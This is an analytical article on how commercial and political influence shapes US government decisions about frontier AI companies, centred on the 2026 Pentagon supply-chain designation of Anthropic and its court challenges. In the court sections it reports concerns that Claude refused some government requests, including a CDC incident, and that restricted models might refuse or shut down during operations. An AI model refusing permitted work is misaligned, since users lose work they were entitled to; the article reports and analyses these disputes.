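# Commercial and political influence on US government decisions about frontier AI companies, and its effect on regulatory consistency

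## What counts as influence and what counts as consistency

The US government makes rules for AI in general, but it also makes decisions about individual AI companies, such as whether one may sell to the military, whether it may offer a particular model abroad, and how officials will examine a model before its release. Most of these companies are frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Examples are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. These few companies compete for the same customers, and their leaders often speak to the officials who make the decisions. When a decision helps or hurts one of them, people suspect that the company's contacts, money or politics influenced it, and that a rival in the same position would have been treated differently.

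Officials have used three powers on individual companies:

- Procurement exclusion shuts a company out of specified government work, for example through a supply-chain risk designation, which is a formal finding that buying from that supplier endangers national security.
- Export licensing obliges a company to get the Commerce Department's permission before it sends named products abroad, and the department can impose this on a single company by private letter.
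- Voluntary pre-release review lets a developer give the government up to 30 days with a model before other outside partners receive it, under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June.

Each power leaves much to officials' judgement. Even under the voluntary review, which expressly creates no mandatory licence, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered after classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Companies have an obvious reason to talk to the officials who make these decisions.

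### Access and influence

Access is the ability to make a case directly to the officials who decide, through calls, meetings, advisory posts or events. Influence is a change in a decision that would not have happened without that access, or without money or a relationship. Commentators often treat the two as the same, partly because visitor logs and guest lists document access and nothing comparable documents influence. The law professor Fred McChesney, in *“Pay to Play” Politics Examined, with Lessons for Campaign-Finance Reform* (2002), remarks that companies pay for influence rather than mere access, just as people buy a cinema ticket to see the film rather than to sit in the theatre. This is a fair point about what companies want, but it does not show that they get it.

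To measure influence, a researcher has to know what policy the official would have adopted if the company had not tried to influence the decision, and nobody ever observes that policy. *Empirical Models of Lobbying* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2019), a review of the economic research, treats this as the field's central problem.

Lobbyists mostly lobby people who already agree with them, which makes the problem worse. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argue that they do this because legislators care about more issues than they have time and staff for. A lobbyist who brings research, political intelligence and labour helps a like-minded legislator get further with something the legislator already wanted. Such legislators look as if they are working for the lobby "when in fact they are working on behalf of themselves". Hall and Deardorff wrote about Congress, but their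 argument probably also applies to presidential advisers, who are short of time too.

A friendly official might have made the same decision without the company's call, in which case the company had access but no influence. Or the company's help might have turned the official's vague sympathy into a signed order, in which case it had influence although nobody changed their mind. The political scientist John Wright, whom Hall and Deardorff quote, said access becomes influence when legislators adjust their beliefs. That leaves out the second case, which is included if influence is defined by comparing the decision with what would otherwise have happened.

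### How a company can reach a decision

A company can supply technical information that officials lack. Its leaders can call or meet the person who decides. The company, its executives or its investors can donate to campaigns and political groups, though Hall and Deardorff judged the evidence that donations buy votes "at best mixed". It can hire former officials, and its people can take jobs in government. Its leaders may also share an official's views on matters such as how dangerous AI is or how far to trust regulators, so that their advice sounds like common sense. Scholars call this cultural capture when it comes from long contact between regulators and an industry, and the officials may not notice it in themselves.

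Other lists are longer. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts, who named industry sway over the media among the channels of influence. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identifies 27 patterns of corporate capture from news articles about large AI events, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. These lists help show where to look for influence, but they rest on what experts believe and what reporters noticed, so they cannot show how often any of the channels changed a decision.

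Official records cover only some of this. Bombardini and Trebbi explain that US disclosure law counts someone as a client's lobbyist only if lobbying takes up more than 20% of their time for that client and they make more than one lobbying contact in the reporting period. A chief executive who calls the president twice a year would fall far below the 20% threshold.

Technical information is the channel of influence that companies can defend most easily, and with some justification. A developer knows what its model can do, which tests it ran and which safeguards failed, and officials who refused to listen would make worse decisions. McCarty, in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry*, models fields in which the regulated firm holds most of the knowledge about what a policy would do, and the agency can learn only by watching how the firm regulates itself. But the firm also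 gains or loses by the outcome. Without lying, it can report the tests that suit it, emphasize dangers that a rival's product happens to have, or recommend a standard that it already meets. An official acting in good faith on true information can therefore still reach the decision the company wanted. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives this gap in knowledge, along with fast innovation and concentrated resources, as a reason why AI is especially prone to capture, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that the process need not be corrupt.

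Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and extracted the sources that each comment cited. Companies' comments contained less evidence for their length than other comments did, the opposite of what we would expect if companies were swamping regulators with technical material. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators through information.

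This is more reassuring about public comments than about private conversations. Anyone, including a competitor, can read and answer a posted comment. A private conversation leaves no record in a public docket, and the government can issue executive orders and private licensing letters without first taking public comment. Counting citations also misses claims that a company bases on its own laboratory work and makes without citing a source.

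### Industry bends the state, or the state presses industry

Two theories could explain dealings between a company and an official, and they differ on which side pressures the other.

Regulatory capture is the steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry. In the classic source, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler proposed that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit", rather than mainly to protect the public. (Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there.) Firms want to use the state's power to coerce, which they lack themselves. Stigler argued that US oil refiners had sought import quotas instead of cash because they would have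 had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer. He hypothesised that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry by rivals, and pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. The industry provides votes and resources in return for such favours, and it usually avoids opposition because each voter loses too little to find out.

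Stigler inferred a rule's purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think this test is far too easy to meet, because every rule benefits somebody. Their best example is an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would in time come to share the railroads' views. The letter proves only that one interested observer predicted capture, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof of capture.

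Carpenter and Moss therefore ask for three things before anyone diagnoses capture:

1. an account of the public interest that is specific enough for someone to show it wrong;
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Neither motive nor benefit is enough to meet the third requirement. They concede that such a demanding standard may miss real cases, but they consider false alarms much more common. The standard is especially hard to meet for decisions made in private, because the only evidence of intent may be a conversation that nobody wrote down. The first requirement is also hard to apply, because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests that one workable measure is what Congress has put into statute,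 provided that the courts have upheld it if it was challenged.

Capture, as Carpenter and Moss define it, also comes in degrees, and it can mean less regulation as well as more. They call it corrosive capture when firms get a rule weakened or dropped against the public interest. A frontier AI company that talked officials out of a justified safety review would fit their definition of capture, as would one that got a rival banned.

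Rent extraction, by contrast, is officials' use of threatened or actual restrictions to obtain money, concessions or loyalty from companies. ("Rent" here means, roughly, what a producer earns above its costs.) McChesney illustrates it with a tax of one dollar on a six-pack of beer. The tax would bring revenue to the treasury and reduce brewers' profits. Brewers would therefore pay up to the amount of that loss into politicians' campaigns to stop it. Some legislators call such proposals "milker bills" or "fetcher bills". In 1987 Jim Leach, a congressman from Iowa, introduced a bill to curb speculation in financial futures, and a colleague from Illinois told him that it was shaping up as a fetcher. Nothing suggests that Leach had meant it as one. Because a sincere proposal can bring in money just as well as a cynical one, extraction is hard to tell from ordinary policymaking.

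Payment need not be in cash. McChesney mentions political endorsements, promises to keep a plant open, and silence about a bill the company would normally oppose. He was arguing against limits on campaign donations and relies heavily on newspaper anecdotes about legislators, so his account is more useful for describing the mechanism than for measuring how common it is.

The theories differ most clearly over a company that has no allies in government. On Stigler's account, such a company receives no favours and is exposed to whatever rules its better-connected rivals want. Any rule that burdens it should benefit a rival, and a thorough search should find that rival asking for the rule. Restrictions that benefit no competitor fit the theory badly, and Stigler treated regulations that simply hurt an industry as exceptional.

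Rent extraction does not require any rival to gain. A company attracts threats because it is wealthy and cannot escape. If officials are extracting rent, a demand should accompany the restriction, and the pressure should ease if the company pays or gives way and harden if it refuses. Officials may even carry out a threat at some loss to themselves. In an earlier paper, *Rent Extraction and Rent Creation in the Economic Theory of Regulation* (1988), McChesney reasons that a politician must convince producers that he will accept losses now for larger gains later. Punishing one company would then warn the others. McChesney says potential victims can defend themselves by staying scattered and unorganised, so that collecting from them costs more than it brings in. That may work for millions of small taxpayers, but not for a handful of very large AI companies.

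Officials may instead have sincerely concluded that the company was a risk. In that case, the restriction should follow the evidence of risk and also apply to well-connected companies with the same problem.

### Three kinds of consistency

Regulatory consistency means that the government treats similar companies the same way, keeps rules stable unless the facts change, and acts for the reasons it states. A decision can meet one of these standards and fail another.

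Suppose the Commerce Department sends letters on the same day to two developers, Alder and Birch, requiring each to obtain a licence before offering its newest model abroad. The stated reason is that government tests found both models could help an attacker break into a power grid. Six weeks later the department withdraws both letters, although nobody has retested or changed the models. It has still treated like companies alike, but its rule has not been stable. If the withdrawal came a day after both companies promised to build data centres in Ohio, the department's action would also no longer match its stated reason, because the data centres would do nothing to protect a power grid.

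Real comparisons are messier. Two developers may sell equally capable models and differ in their safeguards, their foreign customers or the terms of their government contracts, and an official who wants to justify unequal treatment can nearly always point to some difference. What matters is whether that difference bears on the reason given. Stability needs similar care. A reversal after a new test result is perfectly consistent in the sense used here, and in AI new results arrive often. (Companies and investors also value stable rules for their own sake, because they have to commit money years ahead.)

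Inconsistent decisions do not by themselves show influence, because haste, staff changes or a disagreement between two agencies can also produce them. Influence can also lead to equal treatment. If two companies lobbied together for a lax rule, both would benefit from it equally.

### Five questions for each case

The definitions and theories come down to five questions about any decision on a single company.

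1. **Who had access, and when?** The answer should include the companies that had none, and should separate what documents and named officials confirm from what unnamed sources told reporters.
2. **What changed afterwards?** A delay, a narrower definition or a withdrawn letter can matter as much as a new rule.
3. **Did officials treat similar companies alike?**
4. **Does the stated reason fit the record?** If officials cite a danger, there should be some sign that they assessed it, and the remedy should reduce it.
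5. **Which rival explanation fits as well?** Candidates include a real security concern, a legal problem, a dispute inside the government and a view that the official already held.

Answering the second question is not enough to show influence. Suppose a chief executive calls the president on Monday and the president shelves a planned rule on Wednesday. The call may have caused the decision. But the president may already have been wavering and taken the call for that reason, or some news may have prompted both the call and the decision. Heads of large AI companies speak to officials so often that almost any decision will come shortly after a conversation with one of them, and if Hall and Deardorff are right about whom lobbyists talk to, the official was probably already sympathetic. Carpenter and Moss compare claims of capture to a murder inquiry in which neighbours heard the victim arguing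 with his son a few days earlier. The argument is a reason to investigate the son, but not enough to convict him.

Timing would be much stronger evidence of influence if the final decision contained an unusual exception that only one company had requested, if officials had overruled their own staff right after a meeting, if a comparable company had made the same argument without the same access and failed, or if somebody who was in the room described on the record what changed the decision. Public acknowledgement of a company's views is weaker evidence than it looks. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love attributes this to agencies acknowledging comments to build a record they can defend in court.

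Relying on dates can also miss influence. Companies often want officials to leave things as they are, and Bombardini and Trebbi point out that success at this is frequently invisible because the law does not change. If officials draft a restriction and quietly drop it, there may be no public date to compare with the date of a phone call.

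## The Pentagon's supply-chain risk designation of Anthropic

In March 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), described this as the first such designation of an American company. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The government then had to file its internal papers, so outsiders can follow the decision almost day by day. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled largely for Anthropic. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) covers much of the story and sets out the undisputed facts.

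### Two limits in a contract

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had Claude Gov, a version built for national security work. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model could pick a target and launch a strike by itself. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not technically enforce either prohibition or see how the military used Claude.

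In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude's place on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one.

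On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand across the department with a memorandum requiring "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. By then both sides were also arguing in public. Amodei published an essay in January that called for hard limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

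Anthropic had direct access to senior Pentagon officials. From 4 December to 4 March, Amodei exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and on 24 February he met Hegseth in person. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, described that meeting to the court, and the government did not dispute her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from work with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. It is hard to see how both threats could be sincere,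 because the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that it is essential to national security.

### From a post to a designation

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it asked for. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" that was trying to strong-arm the military. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, his statement covered even business that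 had nothing to do with the military.

The paperwork came afterwards. Michael signed a four-page risk memorandum on Monday 2 March, one business day after the posts. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received a letter about it on the 4th. That same morning Michael emailed Amodei new contract language, with the comment "I think we are very close here". On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later appeal ruling, dates this order to 6 March.)

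Hegseth relied on two statutes. The older, 10 U.S.C. 3252, comes from a 2010 law that Congress passed to protect military systems from compromised parts and code. The other, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What the risk is | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of a national security system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation of covered information technology |
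| What officials may do | Exclude the supplier from contracts and subcontracts for the department's national security systems | Bar the supplier from an agency's contracts, and from subcontracts to do the agency's work |
| What they must find in writing | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Other main safeguard | An explanation to congressional committees | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond first, unless national security is urgent |
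| Which court ruled | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, which alone may review these decisions |
| Result | Struck down, 27 August | Upheld, 25 September |

Andrew Tannenbaum, a lawyer at A&O Shearman, calls the second designation the broader of the two (*DoW and Anthropic Showdown Continues*). But neither statute gives officials the power Hegseth claimed in his post, to stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Anthropic also had to sue before it had seen all the reasons. According to its appeal brief, it received the section 4713 determination on 19 March, ten days after it had gone to court (Anthropic, 2026).

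### The government's case

Michael's memorandum argued that Anthropic had gone from a manageable business problem to an unacceptable threat. He wrote that the company had insisted on terms that would restrict the military more than the law did, asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain", used the negotiations for publicity, and become hostile in the press. He also said that during active military operations, its leaders had questioned a use of Claude that their existing contract allowed. He warned that AI models are easy to manipulate, and that the military would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party".

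Michael later gave some of the details. The approval role referred to a meeting on 4 December, where Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. The questioning referred to something an unnamed Anthropic executive had said to a software vendor. Lin noted that the company took no action to stop that use, and that Amodei had told the department before the designation that he did not object to it.

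The phone call is the most persuasive part of the government's case. No commander would want to depend on a supplier answering the phone during an attack, and elected officials have a better claim than a company to decide which lawful operations the country carries out. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, made a version of this argument that does not depend on disliking Anthropic. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier it depends on keeps a say over how it may lawfully use the product.

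Nobody in the litigation denied that the Pentagon may choose another AI vendor. Lin wrote that it was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued at the appeal hearing in May that the government could simply not buy the model if it did not meet the government's needs. The parties disagreed about whether declining to buy would have been enough.

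The government said it would not, because Claude could still reach military systems inside a contractor's product. Lin answered that Michael's memorandum never mentioned this problem, and that ordinary procurement rules already bar contractors from giving most subcontracts above $45,000 to debarred companies. But that rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf items, and a commercial AI model might well count as one. So the government's point about subcontractors is stronger than Lin allowed, even if officials only thought of it later.

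### What Judge Lin found

On 26 March, Lin suspended the presidential ban, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation. By August she had the government's full administrative record, which she called "slim".

Michael's memorandum mainly warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government did not answer Anthropic's evidence that it could not do this. Once the military has installed a Claude model, the model does not change, and Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down. Updating it means replacing it with a newly trained model, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk from future updates. Government lawyers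 then said that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

They also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and that no statute supported Hegseth's order to contractors. They did not claim that the department's own audit of Anthropic's products had found any malicious change, which left "trust" as the only distinction between Anthropic and other vendors.

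Lin then had to decide whether officials had punished Anthropic for its speech. Under the First Amendment test, the company first had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win if it proved that it would have done the same without the speech.

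Lin relied heavily on what the officials had written when assessing their motive. Hegseth accused Anthropic in his post of "a master class in arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memorandum as one of the reasons the risk had grown. Nobody in the department had recorded any supply-chain concern about Anthropic until the dispute became public.

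The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause without speaking publicly, and that Michael would not have kept negotiating if Anthropic's speech had been the motive. Lin thought the negotiations showed that officials were willing to make a quiet deal with Anthropic after punishing it publicly, which suggested that they objected more to the publicity than to the company's negotiating position. She also pointed out that the two limits had been in force for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and gave Anthropic security clearances.

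This is strong evidence about the posts of 27 February, but weaker evidence about Hegseth's threat three days earlier. He explicitly tied that threat to the contract clause and made it before Amodei publicly refused. It could have been ordinary bargaining, if unusually rough, although newspapers had been covering the dispute for weeks and Amodei had already published his essay.

The due process ruling was simpler. The government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work. Under existing case law, the government must give notice and a chance to respond before it does both, unless there is an emergency, and it showed none. Lin thought notice would have made a difference because the memorandum rested on a misunderstanding of how Claude works that Anthropic could have corrected.

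She found that the designation broke the statute as well. Section 3252 is about adversaries who secretly sabotage systems, and Anthropic had openly insisted on a contract term. Nothing in the record discussed any less intrusive measure. The department's own rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it while he was negotiating with the company that he was assessing. (He said that a reorganisation in 2025 had given his office the job, but he did not claim that anyone had changed the rule.)

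The government's later conduct weakened its case. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model for defensive cybersecurity work. Amodei had what the company called productive talks with senior White House officials on 17 April, and according to news reports from around then, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use the model. Lin found it hard to believe that officials who feared sabotage would look for sensitive projects to share with the company they suspected. If they did so because they needed the best cyber model available, then the government was willing to accept the risk it had called unacceptable in March.

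Anthropic lost outright on its claim that the president has no power, under the Constitution or any statute, to tell every agency to stop using one company's technology. Lin held that Anthropic had cited the procurement statutes only in passing, and that under Supreme Court precedent a president does not violate the Constitution merely by exceeding a statute. She still stopped the agencies from carrying out Trump's order, because it was retaliation imposed without due process. Her ruling would not clearly prevent a future president from giving the same order in neutral language after proper notice.

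### What the appeals court found

In the other case, three judges of the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation while they considered it. Clearinghouse's summary of the case and its docket, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, records that they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026) reports that in the first week of June the department rejected Anthropic's request to reconsider, and that Anthropic complained the government had been slow to tell it.

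On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. They cited three facts as "ample support" for the Pentagon: Anthropic trains Claude not to do things the company wants to prevent; these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked; and the recent dispute over an overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

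The majority rejected the constitutional claims too. It found that the department had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to contest the decision. On the speech claim, it held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for favouring more regulation of AI.

Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in the middle of important operations. Katsas was worried that Claude might refuse a task because of its training, which can happen without anyone at Anthropic intervening. Lin had found a different fear groundless, that Anthropic could access a deployed model and switch it off, which it cannot do.

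Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, according to Clearinghouse. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", as Whitford (2026) reported for the news service MLex.

Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same panel or all its judges. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice that Congress required. The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case,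 because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own contracts and subcontracts under section 4713, but the section 3252 designation, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors are blocked.

### Why the courts disagreed

The two rulings differ partly because the statutes do. Lin was applying a definition that required an "adversary", and she did not find one. The statute before the D.C. Circuit covered "any person" who might manipulate a product's function or operation, and the court thought a company that builds refusals into its model could qualify. Both rulings could be right on this point, though Henderson evidently read even the wider definition more narrowly.

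The courts were also judging different actions. Lin had before her the two posts of 27 February, with their insults and their ban on private business, and she read the formal designation in the light of those posts. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a procurement exclusion, which looks a good deal more like a customer's decision. Likewise, the company's right to be heard depended on when the court thought it was due. Lin required a hearing before the designation, while the D.C. Circuit was satisfied with the chance to respond that came after it. (Section 4713 itself lets officials delay notice if national security is urgent.)

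The rulings do conflict on motive. The same official designated Anthropic under both statutes on the same day, after one negotiation. Lin concluded that he was punishing the company for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that he was responding to its refusal of a contract term. The two courts also interpreted the same incidents differently. Government lawyers emphasized a 2025 case in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov, that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem, and that nobody at the agency seemed to suspect malice.

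Politics may have played some part. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, while Biden appointed Lin (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, April 2026). But Henderson, who was appointed by a Republican president, George H. W. Bush, sided with Anthropic.

The majority's reasoning is hard to apply consistently. Every leading AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so if built-in refusals make a model a supply-chain risk, models from OpenAI, Google and xAI carry some of the same risk. The government had also conceded before Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than theirs. That leaves Anthropic's refusal to sign the clause as the difference, but signing it would not have changed how Claude was trained. Government lawyers told Lin that the department feared a secretly altered model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights".

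### OpenAI, xAI and the Pentagon's business

Anthropic's rivals were Pentagon suppliers before the dispute began. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI agreements with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's. In the last week of February 2026, news reports citing an unnamed defence official said xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for work on classified systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks on the evening of 27 February, hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic.

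OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company's agreement included a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance and a principle of human responsibility for the use of force, the two subjects on which Anthropic had refused to give way. But OpenAI had accepted use for all lawful purposes, and its limits largely referred to existing law and Pentagon policy, while Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even where the law permitted the use. If the department objected to suppliers adding their own restrictions to the law, this difference weakens the charge that officials gave OpenAI what they had just denied to Anthropic.

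OpenAI said that it would keep control of its own technical safeguards. In a leaked memo to staff, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei dismissed this "safety layer" as "safety theater". If he was wrong and the layer does restrict the model, then the Pentagon agreed to let OpenAI run the sort of built-in limits that it called a national security risk when Anthropic used them.

OpenAI's and xAI's leaders have also given a lot of money to Trump's side. Altman gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., the main political action committee supporting Trump. Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, most of it to help elect Trump. Amodei wrote in a leaked memo that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation, and had held to its limits. But he was an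 interested party writing on the day of the ban, and Lin reported his explanation without endorsing it.

No document in the case connects a donation to the designation, and the timing of the 2025 agreements does not fit a simple pattern of contracts going to donors. xAI won its agreement weeks after Musk publicly fell out with Trump. Anthropic received one of the same size that summer, although its leaders had not backed Trump. Hegseth's clause formally applied to everyone, and the way out he offered Anthropic when he threatened it had nothing to do with donations. Money may still have affected how patient officials were with each company. Trump's post attacked Anthropic for its supposed politics, and he probably would not have written the same about a large donor.

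There is also no evidence that a rival asked for the designation. Lin's 59 pages contain no finding that a competitor lobbied for it, and they mention OpenAI's deal only through Amodei's memo. No known reporting shows such lobbying either. The record does show that competitors gained. One of Anthropic's partners, with a contract worth several million dollars a year, switched from Claude to another company's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients.

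Rivals also affected the dispute without needing to lobby. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had other vendors who had never raised such concerns, which made his threat to drop Claude believable. Without those vendors, he might have backed down or used the Defense Production Act instead.

Some of the public evidence suggests that Anthropic's rivals did not instigate the designation. Altman said that Anthropic should not receive it and asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and several technology trade associations also filed in support. A rival could still have welcomed the designation privately, but Stigler's theory of capture predicts a rival that wants the restriction and works for it, and so far nobody has found one.

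Rent extraction fits the sequence better. Officials made a demand with a deadline and a threat, and when Anthropic refused, they carried out the threat, despite some harm to a military that was using Claude in a war. McChesney argued that officials sometimes accept such losses so that the next company gives in, and Lin concluded that they wanted to make an example of Anthropic. Still, a military customer that asks for full use of a product is not obviously extracting anything. The case for extraction rests mostly on the penalties that went beyond the contract, such as the bans on sales to civilian agencies and on private business with military contractors. The government found these penalties hardest to defend in court, and it did not try to defend the ban on private business at all.

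### From one company to a general rule

A national security directive of 5 June 2026 addressed government contracts with companies that limit how the government may use their products. It extended the issue beyond Anthropic in the same week that the Pentagon refused to reconsider the company's designation. The Pentagon's own demand already applied to all its AI contracts under Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January.

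A general contract condition treats similar companies more consistently than a social media post about one of them. Suppliers can read the condition before deciding whether to bid, and any company that wants the same limits as Anthropic will meet the same objection. But refusing the condition does not automatically make a company a supply-chain risk. Both statutes still require officials to find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would be enough. The directive could therefore apply the same buying condition to all suppliers while officials still decide case by case which companies to penalize.

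The D.C. Circuit's ruling probably makes it easier to impose the penalty on other companies. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which had joined a brief supporting Anthropic, objected in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. If the ruling survives, officials could impose the same exclusion on a supplier that builds limits into its product and refuses a term the Pentagon calls essential, without having to show that the supplier meant any harm.

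## The model-review order changed after calls to the president

While Anthropic and the Pentagon fought in court, the White House was drafting its executive order on voluntary pre-release review. President Trump was due to sign it on 21 May 2026. He cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from people in the technology industry, and signed an almost identical text on 2 June. The pressure reportedly came from industry this time, unlike in the Anthropic dispute, where officials had put pressure on a company.

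The order grew out of concern about Mythos, the Anthropic model that can find and exploit security flaws in software. In late April the Office of the National Cyber Director, led by Sean Cairncross, began working with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The companies told the office which wording they could not accept, and its legal counsel asked their representatives to sign non-disclosure agreements. An unnamed source said the draft never went through the usual review by other government departments, according to TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), which summarises a Politico report.

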